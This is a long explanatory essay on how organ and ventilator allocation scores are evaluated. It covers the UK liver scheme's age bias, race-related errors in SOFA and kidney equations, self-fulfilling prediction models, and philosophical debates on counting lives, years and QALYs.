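| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

Allen and colleagues evaluated the scheme's first two years, which were its best. When the review's counts are pooled, about 11% of patients died or deteriorated before the scheme, 7% in its first two years and 9% in the next four. One-year survival after transplant did not differ significantly between periods, either for livers that the scheme covers (p = 0.53) or for livers from donors after circulatory death, which it does not cover (p = 0.59).

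In the later years, a smaller share of patients got a transplant within a year than before 2018, yet slightly fewer died. A good ranking would produce this result when there are too few livers, but so would hospitals starting to list patients who were less ill.

Of about 6,600 liver transplants in the ninety months, about 2,400 used a liver that a center had accepted for a named patient on the scored list. The other livers reached patients by other routes, so even an excellent score could have only a modest effect on the total.

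### What else changed at the same time

The number of donors also changed. American hospitals performed a record 3,375 adult lung transplants in 2024, according to the annual data report from OPTN/SRTR. The share of donor lungs that hospitals used barely moved after the 2023 change, from 17.0% to 17.5%, so most of the additional transplants must have come from additional donors. In the first six months there were 156 more transplants and 29 fewer deaths or removals, so the extra lungs could account for a good part of the fall.

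Surgeons also got better at using organs. Kwon and colleagues found that the proportion of lungs that came from donors after circulatory death rose from 6.2% to 9.4%, and that surgeons more often restored blood flow to the organs before removing them. British centers have started using machines that keep a liver supplied with fluid outside the body, but the national transplant form doesn't record how long a liver spends on one. NHS Blood and Transplant therefore cannot tell how much of the change in liver storage times is due to these machines rather than the offering scheme.

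Some trends started before the new rules. The share of British patients who got a liver within a year had already risen from 65% to 71% before the scheme began. Shin and colleagues note that deaths among adults waiting for lungs in the United States had been falling for a decade.

During the pandemic, from March 27 to July 9, 2020, British centers could give a liver to any clinically urgent patient instead of the one the computer had selected. Four centers later closed temporarily, and non-urgent patients had their listings suspended until April 2021. NHS Blood and Transplant also re-estimated the score in October 2022 and stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital in May 2023. A comparison of the years before and after 2018 therefore mixes the effects of the original score with those of the pandemic and the later revisions.

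Better designs can remove some of these problems. Following deaths over several years, as the Vanderbilt researchers did, shows whether the trend changed when the rules did. Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group's outcomes with the change in another's over the same period. *The effect of acuity circles on deceased donor transplant and offer rates* (2021) used this method to study a 2020 change in how far American livers travel, comparing candidates with different MELD scores. The comparison cancels out the pandemic's effect if it cut everyone's chances by the same proportion, but it also cancels out any benefit that every group shared. Because the groups compete for the same livers, one group's gain is partly another's loss, which makes the difference between them look larger than either change alone. The method can show whom a new rule favored, but it provides little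 evidence on whether fewer people died in total.

### Replaying the waiting list

A simulation avoids much of this by running the old and new rules on the same patients and donors. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) did so with American records from 2018 and 2019. In the simulation, 435 patients died waiting under the old rules and 260 under the weights that OPTN later adopted, a fall of 40%. The number of transplants hardly changed (5,056 and 5,064) because the number of donors was fixed, and two-year mortality among recipients was 23.4% under both. The forecast was made before the rules changed, and real deaths then fell sharply, though by less than predicted. This agreement is the best evidence that the score itself prevented deaths.

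Shin and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this method for a newer simulator. Their program adds each patient and donor on the date they appeared in the real records. Whether a hospital accepts an offer depends on a probability estimated from past decisions. The hardest case is a patient who received lungs in reality but not in the simulation, because nobody knows how long that patient would have lived without them. The program finds a similar patient who never got a transplant and uses that patient's survival time. Replaying the records also assumes that hospitals would list the same people whatever the rules, which would have been badly wrong in 2005.

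Simulators have had few tests against real events. In *Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing*, Lehr, Skeans and Valapour (2020) compared predictions from the simulator behind the 2023 score with what happened after the 2017 change in how far donor lungs were shared. The simulator had predicted no real change in overall deaths or transplants, and there was none in the following year. This was an easy test, since a model that ignored the rules would also have passed. The simulator also predicted more transplants for patients with scarred lungs and for the most urgent patients, but neither gain appeared. It used patient data from 2009 to 2011, and the number of donors grew by 41% between 2011 and 2018.

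A worse failure followed in 2023. The simulation had forecast more transplants for patients with blood type O, who can receive organs only from type O donors, but they got 276 in the first three months, down from 308 in the three months before. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the program had mistakenly let type O patients receive lungs from donors of every blood type. That September, OPTN raised the maximum points for type O from 0.455 to 5. About half of all candidates have type O, so the error may also have distorted the forecast of total deaths.

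Simulations collected in *The way forward*, a thesis chapter on Eurotransplant, suggest that adding sodium to MELD would prevent 2% to 3% of American waiting-list deaths and that MELD 3.0 would prevent less than 1%. Changing Belgium's rules for exception points could prevent up to 10% of waiting-list deaths there. On these figures, further gains are more likely to come from changing the rules around the formula than from refining the formula itself.

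### What a fall in waiting-list deaths leaves out

Judging allocation rules by deaths on the waiting list favors rules that prioritize urgency. In the earlier example, Ben would gain 26 more months of life from the liver than Ada would, but that year's statistics would include one waiting-list death if he got it and none if she did.

A reform can also reduce deaths on the waiting list but increase deaths after surgery. Suppose 100 patients join a list and half of them get a liver. If waiting-list mortality falls from 18% to 10%, eight fewer people die waiting. If five-year survival among the 50 recipients falls from 79.9% to 60.3%, about ten more die after the operation. Those percentages come from the two European studies of MELD, which describe different centers, so the calculation only illustrates how a reform could reduce waiting-list deaths without saving lives overall. Survival from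 the day of listing, which Allen and colleagues measured, captures both kinds of death, but few evaluations report it. The American lung score counts five years of survival after surgery, which its first recipients will not reach until March 2028.

None of these figures include people who never join the waiting list. If hospitals stop listing patients whom a new score would rank low, deaths on the list may fall while those patients die without being counted.

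A change in scoring can also shift deaths between groups of patients without changing the total. Lyden and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the corrected points for blood type O had applied from the first day of the 2023 score. Over the first six and a half months, about 105 people would have died waiting either way. Type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and between four and five fewer deaths. Type A patients would have had about 48 fewer transplants and four more deaths. The British score raised overall survival, according to *The way forward*, but inadvertently made it harder for younger patients and people with liver cancer to get a transplant.

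## How do the predictions go wrong, and who loses by it?

The British liver score puts younger patients at a disadvantage mainly because its forecasts stop after five years. In a 2024 study, researchers measured the effect by running the score on records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data. Of the unit's 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker by their blood tests than those aged 25 to 49 (both groups had a median MELD 3.0 score of 18), but the older group's median benefit score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group.

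The first three rows of the table calculate that gap from the study's median forecasts. The totals differ slightly because a difference between medians is not the same as the median of the differences. The last three rows remove the five-year limit and use invented figures for the later years.

| Days of life per patient | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| With a transplant, first five years | 1,599 | 1,573 |
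| Without a transplant, first five years | 263 | 861 |
| **Benefit with the five-year limit** | **1,336** | **712** |
| With a transplant, later years (assumed) | 2,922 | 7,305 |
| Without a transplant, later years (assumed) | 0 | 365 |
| **Benefit with no limit** | **4,258** | **7,652** |

The calculation assumes that 80% of both groups are alive five years after a transplant, and that older survivors then live another 10 years and younger ones another 25. Without a transplant, 20% of the younger patients reach five years and then live five more, while none of the older patients reach five years. With the limit, the older patient gains almost twice as much as the younger one. Without the limit, the younger patient gains 1.8 times as much as the older one. This reversal doesn't depend on the generous figure of 25 years, because the younger patient gains more as long as younger survivors can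 expect to live over about three and a half years longer than older survivors.

A ten-year limit would probably not be enough to close the gap between the two groups. If every younger survivor lived through the second five years and older survivors lived four of them, the younger group's average would rise by 1,461 days and the older group's by 1,169. The gap would shrink by 292 days, less than half of the current 624.

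Almost all of that gap comes from the score's model of survival without a transplant, whose forecasts differ by 598 days. The other model's forecasts, of survival with a transplant, differ by only 26 days, because most recipients of any age live close to the maximum of 1,826 days. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers justified it largely by saying that it accounts for survival after surgery.

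The designers limited the prediction to five years because they had too few longer records. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would undercount what younger people stood to gain. In the Edinburgh data, some patients over 60 could score high enough for a likely offer while their liver disease was still too mild to meet the minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients would have had to be dangerously ill to score as high. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had learned of the score by accident and found that her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal.

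### Replies and revisions

The best defense of the scheme is that waiting-list deaths fell in its first two years and death rates evened out across age groups. An older person may well be in more danger than a younger one with the same blood tests, in which case a list that minimizes deaths will favor older people. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient charities that criticize the score, acknowledges that fewer people now die waiting.

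The charities complain that counting deaths misses how ill people are while they wait. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), which scars the bile ducts, typically appears in a person's twenties or thirties and can make life miserable for years before it becomes fatal. One patient, who got a liver at 39 after more than three years on the list, had been too ill to work since the second year. Judged by deaths alone, a scheme succeeds if such a person survives until the operation, even if it has served them badly.

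Another reply concerns liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, pointed out that the score forecast longer survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, defended the ranking. According to a reader's summary posted under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify making some of them wait, but it does not explain the age gap in Edinburgh, which appeared among patients with chronic liver disease in general.

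The October 2022 re-estimate of the score was meant to correct the disadvantage for cancer patients, but the charities were still asking in 2025 whether it had. The May 2023 change removed hospital stays from the calculation but did nothing about age. People whose long-standing liver disease suddenly causes other organs to fail, many of them young adults, have gained priority outside the score. According to the British Liver Trust's *World-first liver transplant priority offers "genuine hope"* (2024), 70% of them used to die within 28 days. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026) places them in the same tier as children with hepatoblastoma, ahead of the scored list.

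A formal review of the whole scheme went further. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to the review's draft, the draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with quality of life counted as part of need and age not used as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a public calculator and an appeals process, and showed that some changes agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of that year that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is apparently the liver specialist who co-wrote the letter about cancer.

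### Unequal errors by race

A forecast can be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates, therefore has to hold within each group as well as overall. If a score predicts a 30% risk of death but only 25% of the Black patients with that score die, it overstates their risk, and a triage plan that favors people likely to survive will give them too low a priority.

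Doctors devised the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) in the 1990s to describe how ill intensive care patients were. It scores six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states planned to use SOFA to ration ventilators, usually by sorting patients into a few priority bands.

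Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, tested the SOFA score on more than 110,000 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. A simulated triage plan wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. Removing creatinine, the score's kidney measure, reduced the error. One likely reason is that chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, often keeps creatinine high, and a long-standing high value does not signal the same danger as a sudden rise.

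Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) found no link between race and priority among 1,127 patients whom staff at two American hospitals had scored under a real triage plan. This is compatible with the error that Ashana and colleagues reported. Equal average scores do not show that a score is calibrated, because if Black patients had better prospects than their scores implied, equal priority would still be too low for them. The sample was also far too small to rule out an error of that size.

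Unlike SOFA, the kidney function estimate that American hospitals used until recently included a term for race, and it also harmed Black patients. Laboratories use creatinine, age and sex to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. An equation published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. Patients who are not on dialysis begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and did not qualify. The unadjusted figure had to fall to about 17.3 instead of 20, a delay of about eleven months for someone losing three points a year.

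OPTN banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022 and, from January 2023, required kidney programs to identify Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 people had received an average of two extra years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported. Waiting time counts heavily in kidney allocation, so two years can bring a transplant much closer, but the correction could not help candidates who had already died waiting.

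Removing the race term did not make the estimates equally accurate for everyone. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared estimates with direct measurements. The old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in others, so some patients who are not Black may now qualify later than they should. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the errors for both groups, which no adjustment to the creatinine formula alone had done.

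American kidney allocation also used race to grade donors. The donor index treated a Black donor's kidney as having a 19.6% higher risk of failure than an otherwise identical one, and more of those kidneys went unused. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reviews a study in which researchers set the race term to zero and re-ran the index on about 67,000 transplants. Race had added almost nothing to the forecast. Without it, the index's c-statistic, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, moved from 0.640 to 0.639, where guessing would give 0.5.

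### Learning from patients who were treated

Models that predict what happens without treatment usually learn from records of people whom doctors were treating. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Few of these patients had died, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have sent them home without the treatment that explained their low death rate. The developers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

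Transplant lists have a subtler version of this problem. Forecasts of survival without a transplant are based on records of people who have not had one, and patients drop out of those records on the day of their operation. Suppose 100 patients have identical blood tests, but 50 of them look frail to their surgeons and get livers within a month. Among the other 50, five die during the year. A model that uses only the blood tests and treats the two halves as alike will put the risk of dying that year without a transplant at 10%. If 25 of the frail patients would have died without surgery, the true risk was 30%. The model therefore understates the danger for frail patients, whom surgeons used to rescue.

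Statisticians call this informative censoring. They can correct for it by giving more weight to patients who resembled the transplanted ones but stayed on the list. The correction works only if the records include what the surgeons saw, and blood tests often don't show frailty.

The cancer anomaly may have a related cause. Doctors list people with liver cancer only while their tumors are small, and these patients often got livers before the disease had time to progress, so the records would show few deaths. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score also used separate models, fitted to separate data, for patients with and without cancer. Each model could look sensible by itself, and the absurdity appeared only when someone ran the same imaginary patient through both. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single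 benefit model for both groups, which would at least put them on one scale.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A poor prognosis can lead doctors to withhold treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prognosis. Becker and colleagues described this in 2001 among patients with bleeding in the brain. The level of medical support mattered more to the outcome than any other factor they examined. Doctors withdrew support from patients they expected to do badly, and the resulting deaths went into the data used for later forecasts.

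Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a prediction model can harm patients without anyone noticing. Their example is radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so a model trained on past patients gives them a poor prognosis, and a doctor may decide to spare them a grueling treatment. But fast-growing tumors can also respond best to radiation, so the doctor may be withholding it from the people it would help most.

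Some invented numbers show why the usual checks miss the harm:

| | Slow-growing tumors (100 patients) | Fast-growing tumors (100 patients) | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year survivors when everyone is treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| One-year survivors when doctors follow the model | 60 | 10 | 0.77 |

The model learned from the first row, so it predicts 60% survival for one group and 40% for the other. Once doctors act on these predictions, 30 more people die. The model's c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients, improves from 0.60 to 0.77 because survival now differs more between the groups. A hospital that judged the model by this measure would conclude that it had succeeded.

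A calibration check would show that the model predicted 40% survival but only 10% of patients survived. The hospital could easily misread this as a sign that the model had been too optimistic. If its statisticians then refitted the model to the new records, it would predict 10% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. Doctors would go on withholding treatment, 10% would survive, and every later check would find the model well calibrated.

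Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, contrary to ordinary practice, that a model is useless for choosing treatment if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. If the treatment matters and the model changes who gets it, survival rates must change too, and the old predictions can't still match them. A model that stays well calibrated therefore had no effect on outcomes. To find out whether a model helps, hospitals have to compare patients treated with it to similar patients treated without it.

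This fault threatens intensive care triage more than organ lists based on urgency. Someone with a very high MELD score usually receives a liver, so the forecast of death within 90 days is seldom tested. A wrong forecast of low urgency is easier to detect, because the patient's death on the list is recorded. The danger in transplantation is in forecasts of survival after surgery. If a score or a selection committee regularly excludes one type of patient because of poor expected survival, nobody collects the results that could show the expectation was mistaken.

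### Ranking people whom the data cannot separate

Scores rank patients in a strict order even when the differences between them are small. The British computer calculates benefit to five decimal places, far beyond what the underlying estimates can support. Suppose one patient's estimated benefit is 1,020 days and another's is 1,000, each with a standard error of 100 days. The first patient gets the liver, but the chance that they really have more to gain is 56%, because the standard error of the difference is about 141 days (the square root of 100² + 100²). The gap would have to be about 230 days for the chance to reach 95%.

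Forecasts of survival after a transplant are especially weak. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports a test of the American lung score used before 2023 on more than 11,000 candidates. The score's c-statistic was 0.85 for survival on the waiting list but only 0.58 for survival after a transplant. Its underestimate of survival after a transplant grew with risk, from 10 days in the low-risk group to 70 days in the high-risk group. The 2023 score gives survival after a transplant more weight, so the ranking now depends more on the harder prediction.

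Many countries rank patients for livers by urgency alone, partly because outcomes after a transplant are poorly predicted. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives Australia as an example and suggests that more sophisticated algorithms could predict outcomes well enough to use them in ranking. The improvement may be limited, because much of what determines survival happens later, through infections, rejection and accidents that can't be foreseen from the records on the day of the offer.

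A weak forecast can still be worth using. Somebody has to get the organ, and over thousands of decisions an allocator who follows a forecast that is right 56% of the time will gain more life-years than one who flips a coin. The objection is that the small errors repeatedly hurt the same patients. If the errors were random, each patient would gain from some and lose from others. But a patient's age or diagnosis enters the calculation the same way for every liver, so someone wrongly ranked slightly too low today will be ranked too low again next month.

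Planners often group patients into bands to avoid meaningless distinctions between similar scores. SOFA-based plans treated everyone within a band alike, and American kidney allocation offers the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of candidates with the longest predicted survival. But two patients on either side of a boundary may differ by a single point and face very different chances, even if a lottery is used within each band. The probability of an offer could instead rise gradually with the score, so that patients with similar scores have similar chances.

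### What better data could fix

Recalibrating a score separately for each group, or finding a better marker, can reduce errors like those in SOFA and the kidney estimate. Fuller records of why surgeons chose one patient over another would improve forecasts of survival without treatment. Data on more patients would narrow the standard errors, though chance would still decide much of what happens to any one patient. A lottery among candidates with nearly equal scores would stop the computer from acting on noise and show what happens to similar patients when only luck determines who is treated.

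None of this would remove the age gap in the British score. Its designers chose to predict the days of life a transplant adds within five years, so even a perfect forecast would favor a 65-year-old who would die within months without a new liver over a 30-year-old who would live three years without one and forty with one. Narayanan and colleagues call this a mismatch between the target, which is what the model predicts, and what people wanted to know. They think public descriptions of the score misled readers by listing its 28 inputs and saying little about the five-year limit.

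They suggest three possible remedies: collecting better data, adjusting the ranking until the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or dropping age from the inputs. Dropping age is the easiest to explain to the public, but age affects how long a sick person survives, so the forecasts would get worse and some older patients would die as a result. Adjusting the ranking would keep the forecasts accurate and openly add a preference on top of them, but someone would first have to settle the moral question of whether age may count at all.

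Measuring quality of life raises the same difficulty. The review agreed that the risk of death does not capture everything a patient needs, but found no validated way to measure the rest in people with liver disease. Researchers could develop such a measure, but they would then have to decide how many days of someone else's life a year of unrelenting itching or exhaustion should outweigh. The charities and the designers of the present score would probably give different answers.

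The five-year limit was set because there were too few longer-term records. The charities point out that longer follow-up now exists, so the people redesigning the score can no longer justify the limit on those grounds.

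## Should the number of lives and years saved decide who is treated?

Longer follow-up would let the designers of the British liver score count more of the years that a transplant adds, but it would not settle whether the patient who gains the most years ought to get the liver. Philosophers debating this question start with a choice that looks easier, between saving several people and saving one.

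### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Most people think the owner should save the five, unless one of the six is special in some way. Taurek would flip a coin, which gives everyone a 50% chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

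Taurek starts with the case where David owns the drug, and thinks David could take it without wronging anybody. If the others told him that five deaths would be worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. Taurek thinks the same is true of pain, since however many people have a mild headache, none of them has a migraine. He would rescue five valuable objects from a fire before one because he cares about objects for their value, but he cares about a death because of what the person who dies loses. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes this as counting losses to persons but not losses of persons, and replies that the numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

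Taurek then argues that if David may put his own life first, a friend may also put David's life first, and someone who cares equally about all six people has no reason to favor either side.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejected Taurek's extension of David's permission to bystanders. He argued that David may save himself because the life at stake is his own, so a bystander who would lose nothing does not have the same permission. Many people think a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life. On Taurek's reasoning, a third party could then also save the man's arm and let the stranger die, even though the third party would lose nothing either way. Taurek accepted this, but Parfit could think of nobody else who did.

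Parfit also defended adding up losses. He argued that fifty headaches in one person's life can be worse than one migraine, although that person never feels all fifty together. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering, and it doesn't matter that nobody feels the total, since nobody feels it in the first case either. Parfit granted that a coin toss would give David something of value, a chance of being saved, but thought five lives outweighed it. He denied that saving the five treats David as less than an equal: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

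### Must an extra person tip the balance?

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to reach Parfit's conclusion without his sums. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) sets out their reasoning with three people. If only Alan needs the medicine, the rescuer must save him. If Alan and Bob both need all of it, the rescuer may save either. Suppose instead that half the medicine would save Bob and the other half Christine, while Alan still needs all of it. If the rescuer may still choose either side, Christine can complain that the decision is the same as it would be without her. To give her life the same significance as the others, the rescuer must let it break the tie by saving her and Bob.

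Scanlon had a particular reason to want such an argument. His theory requires moral principles to be justifiable to each person individually, and Otsuka points out in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* that this rules out appealing to the combined claims of different people. Christine seems to avoid this problem by complaining only on her own behalf.

The argument probably does not avoid aggregation, though. Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's, so if the rescuer compares claims one at a time, Alan ties with both Bob and Christine. Alan loses only when the rescuer weighs Bob's and Christine's claims together against his. Kamm and Scanlon say that Bob's claim balances Alan's, leaving Christine's to decide. But this treats Alan's claim as used up, although he still has as much to lose. Scanlon later wrote that he had been under no illusion that he had solved the problem (Zhang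 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

Doggett instead objects that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because a rescuer who chooses Bob must now save her too. She can complain that this is the wrong kind of difference, but that complaint assumes the larger group should be saved.

*Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) explains the deadlock between Parfit and Taurek by comparing voting rules. Both majority rule and unanimity rule treat voters as equals, because swapping two voters' names never changes the result. But only majority rule lets one extra vote break a tie. Parfit's view resembles majority rule, and Taurek's resembles unanimity rule, in which every person has a veto. Equality requires only that nobody's vote is special, so tie-breaking needs its own defense. Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but suspects that no argument from neutral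 premises can refute it.

*Save the Five* tries to justify saving the larger number without trading one person's chances against another's. It asks the reader to imagine six people numbered 1 to 6. Yesterday someone rolled a die and, without looking at it, arranged for the person with that number to go to a small island and the rest to a large one. A rescue ship can reach only one island. Person 1 has a 5/6 chance of being saved if the ship goes to the large island and a 1/6 chance if it goes to the small one. Anyone who could improve person 1's chance without affecting anybody else surely should. The same is true for each of the others, and making the better choice for all six amounts to sending the ship to the large island.

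This argument is the strongest reply to Taurek, but it works most clearly when nobody knows which group they will be in. Taurek conceded something similar about public resources. If islanders buy an evacuation ship together, they might all agree in advance to send it to the larger group, because that gives each of them the best chance of rescue. But if most of them live in the north, the few in the south know the policy will usually leave them behind, and Taurek thought they could fairly refuse it.

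Transplant systems are public resources too, and most citizens do not know what illness they will have. People born with cystic fibrosis are more like the southerners, because they can already tell whether a proposed lung score will count against them. An argument based on everyone's ignorance therefore does not apply to them.

### One liver usually saves one person

Transplant doctors rarely face Taurek's choice between saving one person and saving several. They come closest when one patient, like Taurek's David, needs both a liver and a heart that could have gone to two people. British rules put patients who need a second organ ahead of the scored list, so one person receives the organs instead of two. The reverse question arises when surgeons can split a liver between an adult and a child, because one organ could then save two people instead of one.

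Usually one liver saves one person, whoever gets it. In the earlier example, Ben gains 84 months from the liver and Ada gains 58. Ranking Ben first means comparing the size of two people's benefits, and none of the arguments for saving the five shows that he should come first. The extra 26 months would go to Ben himself, so there is no third person who could complain of being ignored. *Save the Five* describes a version of Taurek's view on which a rescuer choosing between two strangers need not save the one who expects to live longer. Someone could agree with that and still always save five people before one.

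Counting years as well as lives requires the further premise that the person who stands to lose more has the stronger claim. Parfit's example supports this premise, since nearly everyone would save one stranger's life before another stranger's arm. In one respect the case for counting years is easier to make than the case for counting lives, because it compares one person's loss with another's, as Taurek wanted, and adding up months within a single life is uncontroversial.

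It is hard to say whether one death can be worse than another in the way that a death is worse than the loss of an arm. The British philosopher John Harris has argued that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, however long it would have been. This is hard to believe when the difference in length is extreme. If one patient would live a week with the liver and another forty years, few people would toss a coin to choose between them. Harris's view is more plausible for Ada and Ben, who both stand to lose years.

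### Quality of life and double jeopardy

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a score for their quality, usually 1 for full health and 0 for death. For example, 20 years at a quality of 0.6 equal 12 QALYs. Health economists use QALYs to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it.

Harris called it double jeopardy when hospitals use QALYs to decide whose life to save. A person has the bad luck to be disabled, and the resulting low quality score then puts them behind others for a treatment unrelated to the disability. Two people might value their lives equally and each gain 20 years from treatment, but the one in full health would gain 20 QALYs and the one scored at 0.6 would gain 12.

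Defenders of QALYs can answer that people choosing a rule before they knew whether they would be disabled might want the one that produces the most healthy life. This argument has the same weakness as the one about the ship, because people who are already disabled know how the rule would affect them. The ranking will also be skewed if the scores are set by people without a disability who imagine it as worse than those who live with it find it.

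Quality scores can be used to count how much a treatment improves a patient's life, or to discount the years it saves because of a condition it won't change. The double jeopardy objection applies only to the discount. Suppose a patient with a scarred bile duct would live ten years with or without a transplant, at a quality of 0.5 without it and 0.9 with it. The transplant is worth nothing to this patient if only years count, but 4 QALYs if quality counts too. British liver charities want the score to include this kind of relief. Including it puts nobody in double jeopardy, because the treatment itself produces the improvement. A planner could count such improvements and still refuse to apply the discount.

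A rule that counts only years of life, without adjusting for their quality, will still give lower priority to people whose disabilities shorten their lives. Disability law restricts some of these practices, but the moral objection to them does not depend on the law.

### Who is worst off?

Other rules consider how badly off people are instead of how much they would gain. Suppose four patients will each die within a month without a transplant, and only one liver is available. Hassan was born with a disability that the transplant will not change, and Jonah is the sickest, with only days to live.

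| Patient | Age | Years gained | Quality score | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 20 | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Hassan | 45 | 25 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Iris | 52 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Jonah | 72 | 12 | 0.9 | 10.8 |

Every patient comes first, alone or jointly, under at least one familiar rule:

| Rule | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|
| Sickest first | Jonah |
| Most life-years | Hassan |
| Most QALYs | Iris |
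| Priority to whoever has lived least | Flora |
| Fair innings, with a cut-off at 70 | Flora, Hassan or Iris |

Jonah and Flora can both claim to be worst off, Jonah because he is closest to death and Flora because she has had the least life. Parfit argued that past suffering counts when deciding whom to help, so what matters is whose life as a whole would have gone worst. If the same is true of years lived, Flora is worse off, because she would die at 20 and Jonah has already reached 72.

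Many people seem to agree that age matters. Dossena and Tonetto (2023), in *Allocation of Scarce Life-Saving Medical Resources*, cite one study in which 80% of respondents would save a 35-year-old before a 60-year-old, and another in which respondents treated saving one young person as equivalent to saving seven elderly people. But different reasons for favoring the young lead to different rules. Under the fair innings argument, in the version Dossena and Tonetto take from Harris, 70 years is enough. People below that age have equal claims, so 20-year-old Flora has no priority over 52-year-old Iris. An egalitarian who wants to even out lifespans would give the liver to Flora, however little she gained from it.

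A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who have had less, takes a position between these. If years lived before 40 count triple, Flora's 8 years are worth 24 and Hassan still has priority with 25. If they count quadruple, hers are worth 32 and she has priority. A planner cannot determine from the patients' records whether three or four is the right weight.

The health economist Alan Williams proposed measuring a fair innings over a whole life and in QALYs, since a long life in bad health may fall short of one. By 45 Hassan has had 27 QALYs (45 × 0.6), whereas Iris, if her score has always been 0.9, has had about 47. Iris would gain 18 QALYs from the liver and Hassan 15, so any rule that gives his QALYs more than 1.2 times the weight of hers puts him ahead. His low score, which lost him the liver in the simple QALY ranking, now helps him. Williams's approach does much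 less for someone who became disabled recently. A 45-year-old whose score was 0.9 until an accident last year lowered it to 0.6 would have had about 40 QALYs, and so a much weaker case for extra weight.

Dossena and Tonetto reject all these justifications because of what they imply for newborns. If a hospital can save either a 15-year-old or a newborn, and whoever it saves will live to 70, then egalitarians, prioritarians and people who count years must all prefer the newborn, who has lived less and has more years to gain. Fair innings gives no reason to choose between them. Dossena and Tonetto think it clear that the teenager should come first. They suggest that death harms people more when they have a stronger interest in their own future, and a newborn barely has such an interest. Persad and colleagues similarly faulted "youngest first" for putting infants ahead of adolescents. People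 who do not share the intuition about newborns lack the main reason for giving up the simpler rules.

### Chances in proportion to claims

Under any of these rules, one patient gets the liver and the others get nothing, even if their claims are nearly as strong. The philosopher John Broome argues that this can be unfair. On his account, a claim is something owed to a particular person, and fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, the closest substitute is to give each person a chance of getting it, with better chances for those with stronger claims. Broome accepts that a large enough loss of overall benefit can outweigh fairness.

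If the strength of a claim depended only on years gained, Hassan would have about a 38% chance of the liver, Iris 31%, Jonah 18% and Flora 12%. This weighted lottery would yield 19 years of life on average, compared with 25 from giving the liver to Hassan and about 16 from an equal lottery. A planner who prefers the weighted lottery therefore gives up about six years of life per liver for fairness.

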